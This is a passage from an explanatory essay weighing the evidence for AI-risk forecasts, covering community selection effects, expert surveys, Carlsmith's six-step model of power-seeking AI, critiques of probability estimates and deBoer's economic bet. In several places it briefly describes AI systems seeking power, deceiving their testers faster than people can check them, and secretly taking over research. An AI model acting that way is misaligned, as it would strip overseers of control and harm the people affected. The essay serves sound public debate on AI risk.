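The community also publishes attacks on itself, which a closed sect would be unlikely to do. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk more than anyone and developed many of the first arguments. It then argues that his record of overconfident predictions is at least as strong a reason to distrust his estimates. On the same forum, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* says that recent short timelines all lack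 any evidence. The AI Futures Project paid titotal for finding mistakes in its model.

One dispute on LessWrong suggests that the community neither silences dissent nor always welcomes it. Under TsviBT's post, the longtime contributor Wei Dai objected that Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious even at the time. Dai had argued against them publicly, and thought anyone planning a career in the field could have recognized them instead of deferring. Readers voted his comment up, though Dai warned that the votes might be misleading because one strong early vote had put it on the front page. After a long quarrel over whether Dai had misread him, TsviBT barred Dai from commenting on his posts, but later withdrew the harshest thing he had said about Dai's reading.

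### What do researchers outside the community think?

Selection is a less convincing explanation for fear of AI because people outside the Rationalist community share it. Hinton and Bengio made their names by developing neural networks, and both once said that AGI was far off. Since 2023 Hinton has repeatedly given a range of 5 to 20 years, with low confidence. In 2026 he and Bengio were among more than 20 researchers who warned about an intelligence explosion. Their views aren't completely independent of the Rationalists', whose arguments were widely known by the time the two changed their minds. Their experience is also better evidence about how fast neural networks improve than about what goals a superintelligence would have.

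Short timelines have much less support among researchers in general. Bouchard cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought current approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. One reader replied that "unlikely" leaves room for a chance above 10%, which would be enough to justify working on the danger. Another pointed out that people mean very different percentages by the word. The respondents were judging the AI of early 2025 or before and might answer differently now.

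In the surveys analysed in *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert gives full automation, meaning machines doing all human work, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028. Full automation is a later milestone than AGI as he defines it, but a few years' delay in adopting the technology wouldn't explain a gap of decades. Even the experts' 20% chance by 2048 would be reason enough for governments to prepare.

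Outsiders can be overconfident too. Some respondents apparently put the chance of full automation by 2103 at 100%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a few experts and superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at exactly 0. Nobody has grounds for a literal zero, though these forecasters may have meant a very small number.

Surveys have their own selection effect, because people choose whether to answer. If 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, and 30% of the worried ones reply but only 10% of the others do, 60 of the 140 replies will come from worried researchers. That is 43% of respondents, compared with 20% of all the researchers. The bias could also run the other way if the people who expect AGI soonest are too busy building it to respond. A survey can show that an opinion exists well outside the Rationalist community, but its exact percentages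 are less reliable unless most of the people invited took part.

### When should the reader care?

If someone believes AI is dangerous because many intelligent people have studied it and are afraid, she is treating their fear as evidence. How good that evidence is depends on whether the group attracted people who already agreed, whether they copied their views from each other, and what they stood to gain. She should therefore count independent sources instead of people, and give less weight to groups that mainly attract the already convinced. If she has instead examined METR's data, or worked out for herself whether training is likely to give an AI the wrong goals, it matters much less who first made the argument or what they stood to gain.

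She can't escape the problem entirely, because she can only check the arguments she hears. A reader of Clarke's post also warned that when someone we admire gives technical reasons for a date, we may think we are weighing the reasons when we are only trusting the person. Someone who has already heard the case for danger several times will usually learn more from its best critics than from hearing it again.

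Sceptics who defer face the same difficulty. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* points out that "defer to the experts" could mean following Metaculus, Yudkowsky or a typical machine-learning professor who has thought about timelines for less than twenty minutes. To choose among them, a sceptic must first decide whether forecasting skill, long study of the risk or technical knowledge matters most.

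Someone can allow for the community's biases without putting the risk close to zero. In 2023, a Samotsvety forecaster set out many of these worries about selection and social pressure. The forecaster thought a 70% or 80% chance of AI catastrophe was probably wrong, but still estimated the chance at about 10%.

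## What evidence do the critics want?

A sceptic can ask where a 10% risk estimate came from, even if the forecaster has allowed for the community's biases. Critics have asked for formal models, peer review, probabilities with a stated basis, replicated studies and visible changes in the economy. Rationalists have partly met some of these requests. Other requests set standards that almost no claim about AI's future could meet, including the reassuring ones. The amount of evidence needed also depends on the proposal, since a research grant needs much less justification than a worldwide ban.

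### Cowen's request for a model

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast *EconTalk* that he had asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, and that as far as he could tell nobody had made one in 20 years. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records his argument that people who worry about COVID or climate change can point to models, and that others can see the assumptions and test the results against data even if they dislike the models. Cowen said he was inviting people worried about AI to join "the discourse of science".

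A model that met the literal terms of the challenge already existed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith split the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AIs that plan, understand their situation and have advanced skills | 65% | 65% |
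| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

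Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's model makes disagreements easy to find, because someone who thinks he is too worried can say which of the six probabilities is too high. But all six are his own judgements, and no data set exists to test them against. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned the model and doubted that Cowen would like it.

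Another reader wrote a small simulation in which AIs become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people faster than people can check them. By this reader's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence, so he wanted more than equations. People came to trust climate models because they matched temperature records, and nobody has a record of past encounters with superintelligence. Parts of a model can still be tested, such as how fast AI improves or how often models deceive their testers. The last steps can't be tested, so nobody could meet a demand for a fully tested model in time. A third reader thought that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge" and worse than none.

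### Does multiplying make disaster look unlikely?

Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike Carlsmith's method, because they think it makes the estimated risk too low. Yudkowsky calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Surviving the early stages would show that he was stronger than people had thought, so his chances in the later ones should have been much higher than 50%.

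People also hesitate to give any single step a probability close to 100%, and with six steps a little hesitation goes a long way. If Carlsmith had made each of his first five estimates ten percentage points higher, the result would have been

0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.12

or 12%, more than double. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of the third step is 40% or 50%.

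The estimated risk also depends on how someone divides up the problem. Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong, but Soares has argued that listing what must go right makes more sense, since he thinks humanity has many ways to fail. Suppose people survive only if four things go right, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones. Their chance of survival is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance of disaster is 59%. Listing successes exaggerates the danger for the same reason that Carlsmith's approach understates it.

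A forecaster could guard against this by writing the argument both ways. If her list of failures gives 5% and her list of successes gives 59%, she learns that she doesn't yet have a stable opinion, but she still can't tell from the exercise which list is right.

### Would a journal have helped?

Cowen returned to the subject in June 2025, when the blogger titotal published his critique of the *AI 2027* timeline model. Cowen linked to the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles", called it excellent and took it as a sign that the model should have been submitted to a journal. This conclusion baffled Mowshowitz, because titotal had found the faults within months, the forecasters had answered him in public, and AI research moves too quickly for most researchers to wait for peer review.

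One of Mowshowitz's readers replied that journals arrange this kind of scrutiny *before* publication. An independent editor chooses the reviewers and decides whether the authors have dealt with the objections. titotal's critique was unlikely to reach as many people as *AI 2027* had. Most readers would see pages of supplementary analysis and assume somebody had checked it.

The model's history supports this reader. None of the people who reviewed *AI 2027* in advance raised titotal's objections, and the warning that the forecast relied on intuition came eight months late. One participant in the discussion under *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* thinks reviewers would have insisted on such a warning at the outset, and would probably have rejected the paper anyway. The same participant complains that 80,000 Hours spent $160,000 on a 34-minute video about *AI 2027* and never mentioned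 in it how much of the forecast is the forecasters' own judgement.

But peer review would have been a poor filter for this debate as a whole. titotal's critique was a blog post, so anyone who ignored unreviewed work would have missed the errors it found as well as the model. *Beware* doesn't ask for peer review in every case either. Its author, who has reviewed computer science papers, says that it mainly removes the most blatantly bad work. *AI 2027* lacked a reviewer with the time and expertise to read the code. An organisation can pay for one without a journal, as the AI Futures Project in effect did when it rewarded titotal afterwards.

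### Where would a probability come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence that would justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic, which a referee's approval couldn't provide. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability and find that all three fail for AI.

The forecaster could count similar cases. An insurer knows how often young drivers crash because millions of them have driven. For AI, the answer depends on which cases seem similar. None of humanity's earlier technologies has killed everyone, but many species have died out after meeting humans, who were more intelligent. Nobody can show that either comparison is the right one.

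She could also work from a tested theory. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate whether it will hit the Earth, even if no asteroid of that size has hit in recorded history. No theory of intelligence supports predictions nearly this reliable.

Finally, she could point to her own record as a forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a record on ordinary questions reveals little about skill with very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1% about each of 100 independent disasters, and none of them happens. The evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of

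(0.999 / 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5

which is weak support for an estimate ten times lower than the other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a median chance of 0.38% of causing human extinction by 2100, and the subject experts gave it 3%. Both groups could have had excellent records on everyday questions without anyone being able to tell which of these numbers was better.

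This objection applies to low estimates as much as high ones. If nobody can justify 20%, nobody can justify 0.38% either, and a government that did nothing because of the lower figure would be making the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, much as titotal wants individuals to do in their own lives. They also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

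Alexander has defended giving probabilities for one-off events. He argues that a number is a clearer way of saying "likely" or "very unlikely", and that people can't avoid having such opinions when they act. Governments do this too. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, American officials gave widely different probabilities that he was in the house, and President Obama had to decide anyway. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a probability can be a useful report of what someone thinks without giving others a reason to agree. MIRI's figure of over 90% reflects how worried its leaders are, but to persuade a government they have to rely on the arguments behind it.

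### The demand for replication

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* sets a standard that is easier to apply. Its author takes the term "evidence" from evidence-based policy, where it excludes opinions, intuitions and anecdotes. A result counts as evidence once other researchers have criticised it and obtained similar results. The author added a note clarifying this definition in January 2026, after readers objected to the claim that short timelines lack any evidence.

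The author compares home-made forecasting models to the budgets politicians draw up for a new railway. Supporters assume that many drivers will switch to the train, opponents assume that few will, and each side gets the answer it wanted from its spreadsheet. The author sees the same weakness in any model whose assumptions are mostly guesses, but doesn't accuse the *AI 2027* team of bad faith.

A second complaint is that sound evidence is used to support the wrong claim. METR measures mainly software tasks, and software is unusually easy to check automatically, so companies can train AI on it very effectively. Progress on these tasks is weak evidence of progress on work that can't be checked automatically. The author finds the same leap in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner reasons from AI that matches a clever high-school student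 on some tasks to AI that matches a PhD on all of them.

By this standard, the case for short timelines remains unproven. Statisticians have reanalysed METR's data and found its growth rate fairly robust, but reanalysing data is easier than repeating the measurements with new tasks and new human testers. *Beware* favours having other teams repeat them and reports that none were known to have done so. METR's own results for late 2026 support the complaint about software tasks.

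The main reply in the discussion is that evidence comes in degrees. The critic says METR's measurements are limited, but so are experiments on mice, and medical researchers don't treat those as worthless. Many published findings in other fields have also failed to replicate. The author answers that without some minimum standard, a creationist could call the complexity of life "limited evidence" for a designer and demand that people act on it. That comparison seems unfair to METR, because its graph would have looked different if AI had stalled, whereas the creationist would have claimed support from almost any form of life. A standard that only well-replicated studies can meet would also have left nobody with anything to say about AI in 2020 or today.

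### deBoer's wager

The writer Fredrik deBoer wants AI's promoters to show more and predict less, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). He recalls a distinguished geneticist who told his high-school class in 1998 that the human genome project would do away with doctors within ten years. He also points out that American productivity grows about as fast today as it did in the mid-1990s, before smartphones existed and most people used the internet.

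In February 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the US economy would stay "normal" for three years. He said he chose economic statistics because nobody has a scientific definition of AGI, so people can "move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*). He listed 17 conditions and would lose if any one failed. zeshen reproduces them all in *zeshen's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong. The table gives the most relevant ones.

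| Measure | What deBoer needs on 14 February 2029 |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | no higher than 18% |
| GDP after inflation | between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
| Labour productivity | growth of no more than 8% in any year or 20% in three years |
| S&P 500 share index | between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |
| Jobs in professional and business services | a fall of no more than 35% |
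| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, taken together | a fall of no more than 45% in jobs |
| Any single occupational category in the official statistics | a loss of less than half its jobs |

These limits are wide enough that deBoer could still win after enormous upheaval, for example if unemployment reached 17% and share prices fell by half. He explained in a comment on Kling's post that he needed wide limits so that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't make him lose, since the pandemic had briefly pushed unemployment to about 15%.

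His last condition is much easier to break, because the official statistics include some very small occupations. A trader on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money prediction market, points out that if "category" covers those occupations, deBoer could lose the whole bet because companies stopped hiring interpreters and translators. zeshen sides with deBoer on every condition except this one.

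Traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning in late February. In April, a related Manifold market put the chance that the occupational condition would hold at 71%, with 78% for productivity, 86% for GDP, and 85% each for the group of five professions and for the income share of the richest 1%. If these five conditions were independent, the chance that all of them would hold would be only

0.71 × 0.78 × 0.86 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.34

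or 34%. The two markets are months apart and play-money prices are rough, but the gap makes sense if traders expect the conditions to fail together. An AI that could replace most accountants would probably also make GDP jump.

Alexander declined the three-year version of the bet. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that his median for AGI was the early 2030s and that such large effects might take a few more years. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote. deBoer thought this was a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

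The accusation doesn't fit Alexander well, because he had been giving similar dates since *AI 2027* came out. It fits some company executives better. That same week, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. deBoer's bet would test Suleyman's prediction reasonably well, although companies may be slow to adopt an AI that could already do the work.

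Alexander's counter-offer is also flawed, because the economy could exceed deBoer's limits over ten years without a singularity. GDP would pass the upper limit with strong growth of just over 3% a year. Productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, according to TBPN Digest, and ten years at that rate would add 30%, well over the 20% allowed. The two men would have to widen the limits before a bet for 2036 could test anything about AI.

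If deBoer were to win in 2029, believers in AGI would have reason to change their minds only a little. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2034 a 50% chance. She thinks the economy would still look normal in early 2029 in 75% of the cases where AGI is on its way by then, and in 95% of the others. A normal economy should lower her estimate to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.44

or 44%. For Alexander the change would be smaller still, because his median estimate in Astral Codex Ten has AGI arriving in 2034 and then taking ten years to do half of knowledge work. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, yet expected many or all of his limits to fall within six to eight years. A quiet economy in 2029 would count heavily against Suleyman and other people who promised rapid upheaval.

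Another drawback of waiting for economic effects is that the statistics could look normal until the dangerous part had begun. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over research inside one company before it changes most people's jobs. This makes the theory hard to refute with economic data, which is a weakness, but it also means that normal data are only limited reassurance. Some forecasters still accept bets on growth. One of deBoer's readers says he bet the AI Futures Project that real US GDP would not grow by more than 20% a year on average over any five years ending by 2030.

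### Can anyone forecast new knowledge?

Critics who ask for models, track records or wagers assume that better evidence would produce better forecasts. Admirers of the physicist David Deutsch think that, for AGI, no amount of evidence would help. Their argument, which goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, is that if we could predict the content of a discovery, we would already have made it. They conclude that nobody can predict any part of the future that depends on discoveries still to come. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls attempts to do so *prophecy*, and uses *prediction* for conclusions that follow from a good explanation of how something works.

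Deutsch believes that AGI needs a discovery of this kind. He has argued that nobody understands how people create new explanations, and that we can't program a machine to create them until we do. On this view, a METR graph is no more relevant to the date of AGI than a graph of candle brightness would have been to the date of the light bulb, and the date from the *AI 2027* model would be useless even if its mathematics were flawless.

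In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost at once. Averaging the experts' opinions that week would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

However, people can sometimes predict how fast knowledge will grow without knowing what it will contain. Engineers in 1970 couldn't have described the chips of 2000, but those who expected chip density to keep doubling about every two years were right. The participants in AI Digest's survey didn't know which techniques would raise FrontierMath scores in 2025, but their median forecast was within one percentage point of the actual score. Popper's argument that nobody can know a discovery in advance is compatible with noticing that a large and growing group of researchers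 makes discoveries at a fairly steady rate.

The objection is therefore as strong as the claim that AGI needs a fundamentally new idea. Trends are useless if AGI requires an insight like Szilard's, but if existing methods and more computing power are enough, forecasting AGI is closer to forecasting chips. Nobody knows which is true, so a sensible forecaster should give each possibility some weight. This is a good reason for the long tail in Lifland's forecast, which reaches past 2050.

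Deutsch's argument also gives sceptics little reassurance. Rutherford was a sceptic when he dismissed the prospect of atomic power in 1933. If the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, no one can say that AGI is at least 50 years away, or that researchers will have learned to control it by the time it arrives.

### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

Cowen has made a different argument based on uncertainty. In March 2023 he wrote that AI will change the world so radically that nobody can see where it leads, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander called this reasoning the *Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the inference that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He argued that if an enormous alien spaceship were approaching the Earth, our ignorance of its purpose would be a poor reason to relax.

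Cowen's argument is somewhat better than this summary. He thinks that any detailed story about the distant future is unlikely to come true, and that most such stories in the past have been wrong. That is a fair reply to a specific scenario such as *AI 2027*. It is a weaker reply to the general claim that people may lose control of machines more capable than themselves, because that could happen in a great many ways. A LessWrong reader pointed out that real uncertainty should make optimists more worried and pessimists such as Yudkowsky less worried.

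The philosopher Richard Chappell similarly argues that someone who suspends judgement about whether AI could be catastrophic can't treat the chance as practically zero, because that would be a confident belief. Even a modest probability is a reason to take precautions. So critics who show only that the case for doom is unproven have not shown that we can ignore the risk.

In a 2021 article, Alexander also objected that journalists use the phrase "no evidence" both for claims that researchers have tested and found false and for claims that nobody has tested. Early in 2020, officials said there was no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, and many readers understood them to mean that it didn't. Similarly, no one has run a proper trial to show that parachutes save people who fall from planes at altitude. *Beware* uses "no evidence" in a stricter sense and explains it,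 but a reader who saw only the claim that short timelines lack any evidence could easily conclude that someone had refuted them.

### Enough evidence for what?

These disputes become easier once we ask what decision the evidence is supposed to support. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the danger, and the catastrophe would cost *L*. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe, *p*, satisfies

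p > C / (e × L)

In an invented example, a research programme removes a tenth of the danger and costs the equivalent of a ten-thousandth of the catastrophe's harm. It is worth funding if *p* is above 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.1%. A worldwide halt removes half the danger but does a twentieth as much harm as the catastrophe, through delayed cures, lost freedom and a greater risk of war. It is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. Someone who puts *p* between 0.1% and 10% could therefore reasonably fund the research and oppose the halt.

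Belief has no such threshold, so a person can raise her estimate from 2% to 3% because of a suggestive experiment. "Unproven" is a strange objection to somebody who gives the disaster a 10% chance, since she is already saying it probably won't happen.

Most critics accept weak evidence as a reason for research. *Beware* supports studies of AI risk even where existing results are shaky, because confirming or refuting them is valuable. It also says governments should prepare for AI threats as part of the general emergency planning that Finland already does. In a study of disagreements about AI risk, one of 11 sceptical forecasters wrote that the group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1–1% is frighteningly high.

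The author of *Beware* still doubts that donors should choose AI over causes with better evidence, such as global health. Another participant in that discussion explains why uncertain estimates deserve a discount. If a donor compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate, she will tend to pick one that somebody has overestimated. A simple correction, which assumes that true benefits average zero, is

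corrected estimate = original estimate × V / (V + s²)

where *V* measures how much the true benefits vary between causes and *s* is the typical error in the estimate. If *V* is 1, an estimate with an error of 1 keeps half its value, while one with an error of 10 keeps about 1%. The uncertain cause would have to look about 50 times as good to come out ahead. This is a strong argument for caution, but some donors think preventing extinction is thousands of times as valuable as their other options, and for them AI would still win. The discount is only as reliable as the guess about *s*.

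A halt requires much more evidence, because it would impose large and certain losses on people who never agreed that there was a danger. Cowen objects that the worriers are too willing to limit freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain, according to a summary of the *EconTalk* episode that he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). The formula above also becomes dangerous here, because someone who makes *L* large enough, for instance by counting all the people who might ever live, can justify any measure with a tiny *p*. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much more persuasive against a treaty enforced by bombing than against a research budget. To justify such a treaty, governments would need reasons that people outside the Rationalist community can check, and those don't yet exist for a figure like 90%.

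But these reasons may arrive too late. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written for governments, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early action may prove useless, while waiting may leave society unprepared. *Beware* expresses alarm that an expert panel would consider acting on insufficient evidence. But a government that does nothing has also made a decision without sufficient evidence. Governments can reduce the problem by funding sources of better evidence now, such as outside audits of AI companies, and by announcing in advance which findings would lead them to do more.

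### What the two sides would look for

Some of the people who disagree most about AI have tried to work out which findings those would be. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with several contributors to *AI 2027* and published in *Asterisk* in 2025, lists what both sides believe. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until *strong AGI* exists, meaning AI of the kind that *AI 2027* describes. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They therefore disagree mostly about whether it is coming soon, and much less about what it would mean.

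They also agree that AI will probably soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. Record scores therefore can't settle their disagreement, although journalists often report them as if they could. Performance on real work is more informative. The statement allows that AI may still regularly fail at mundane tasks that people find easy, and that strong AGI may not arrive this decade. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if models in 2029 still pass the hardest examinations but can't handle a routine office job without supervision. *AI 2027* will look right if companies can leave AI to run whole projects for weeks, including projects whose results nobody can check automatically.

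The other source of evidence is research inside AI companies. Everyone who signed the statement thinks a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They support transparency, auditing and reporting, and want governments to get better at tracking the industry. An outside auditor could see whether new models were arriving faster because AI did the research or only because the company had bought more chips. METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 was an early attempt at this, but outsiders still have to take much of it on trust.
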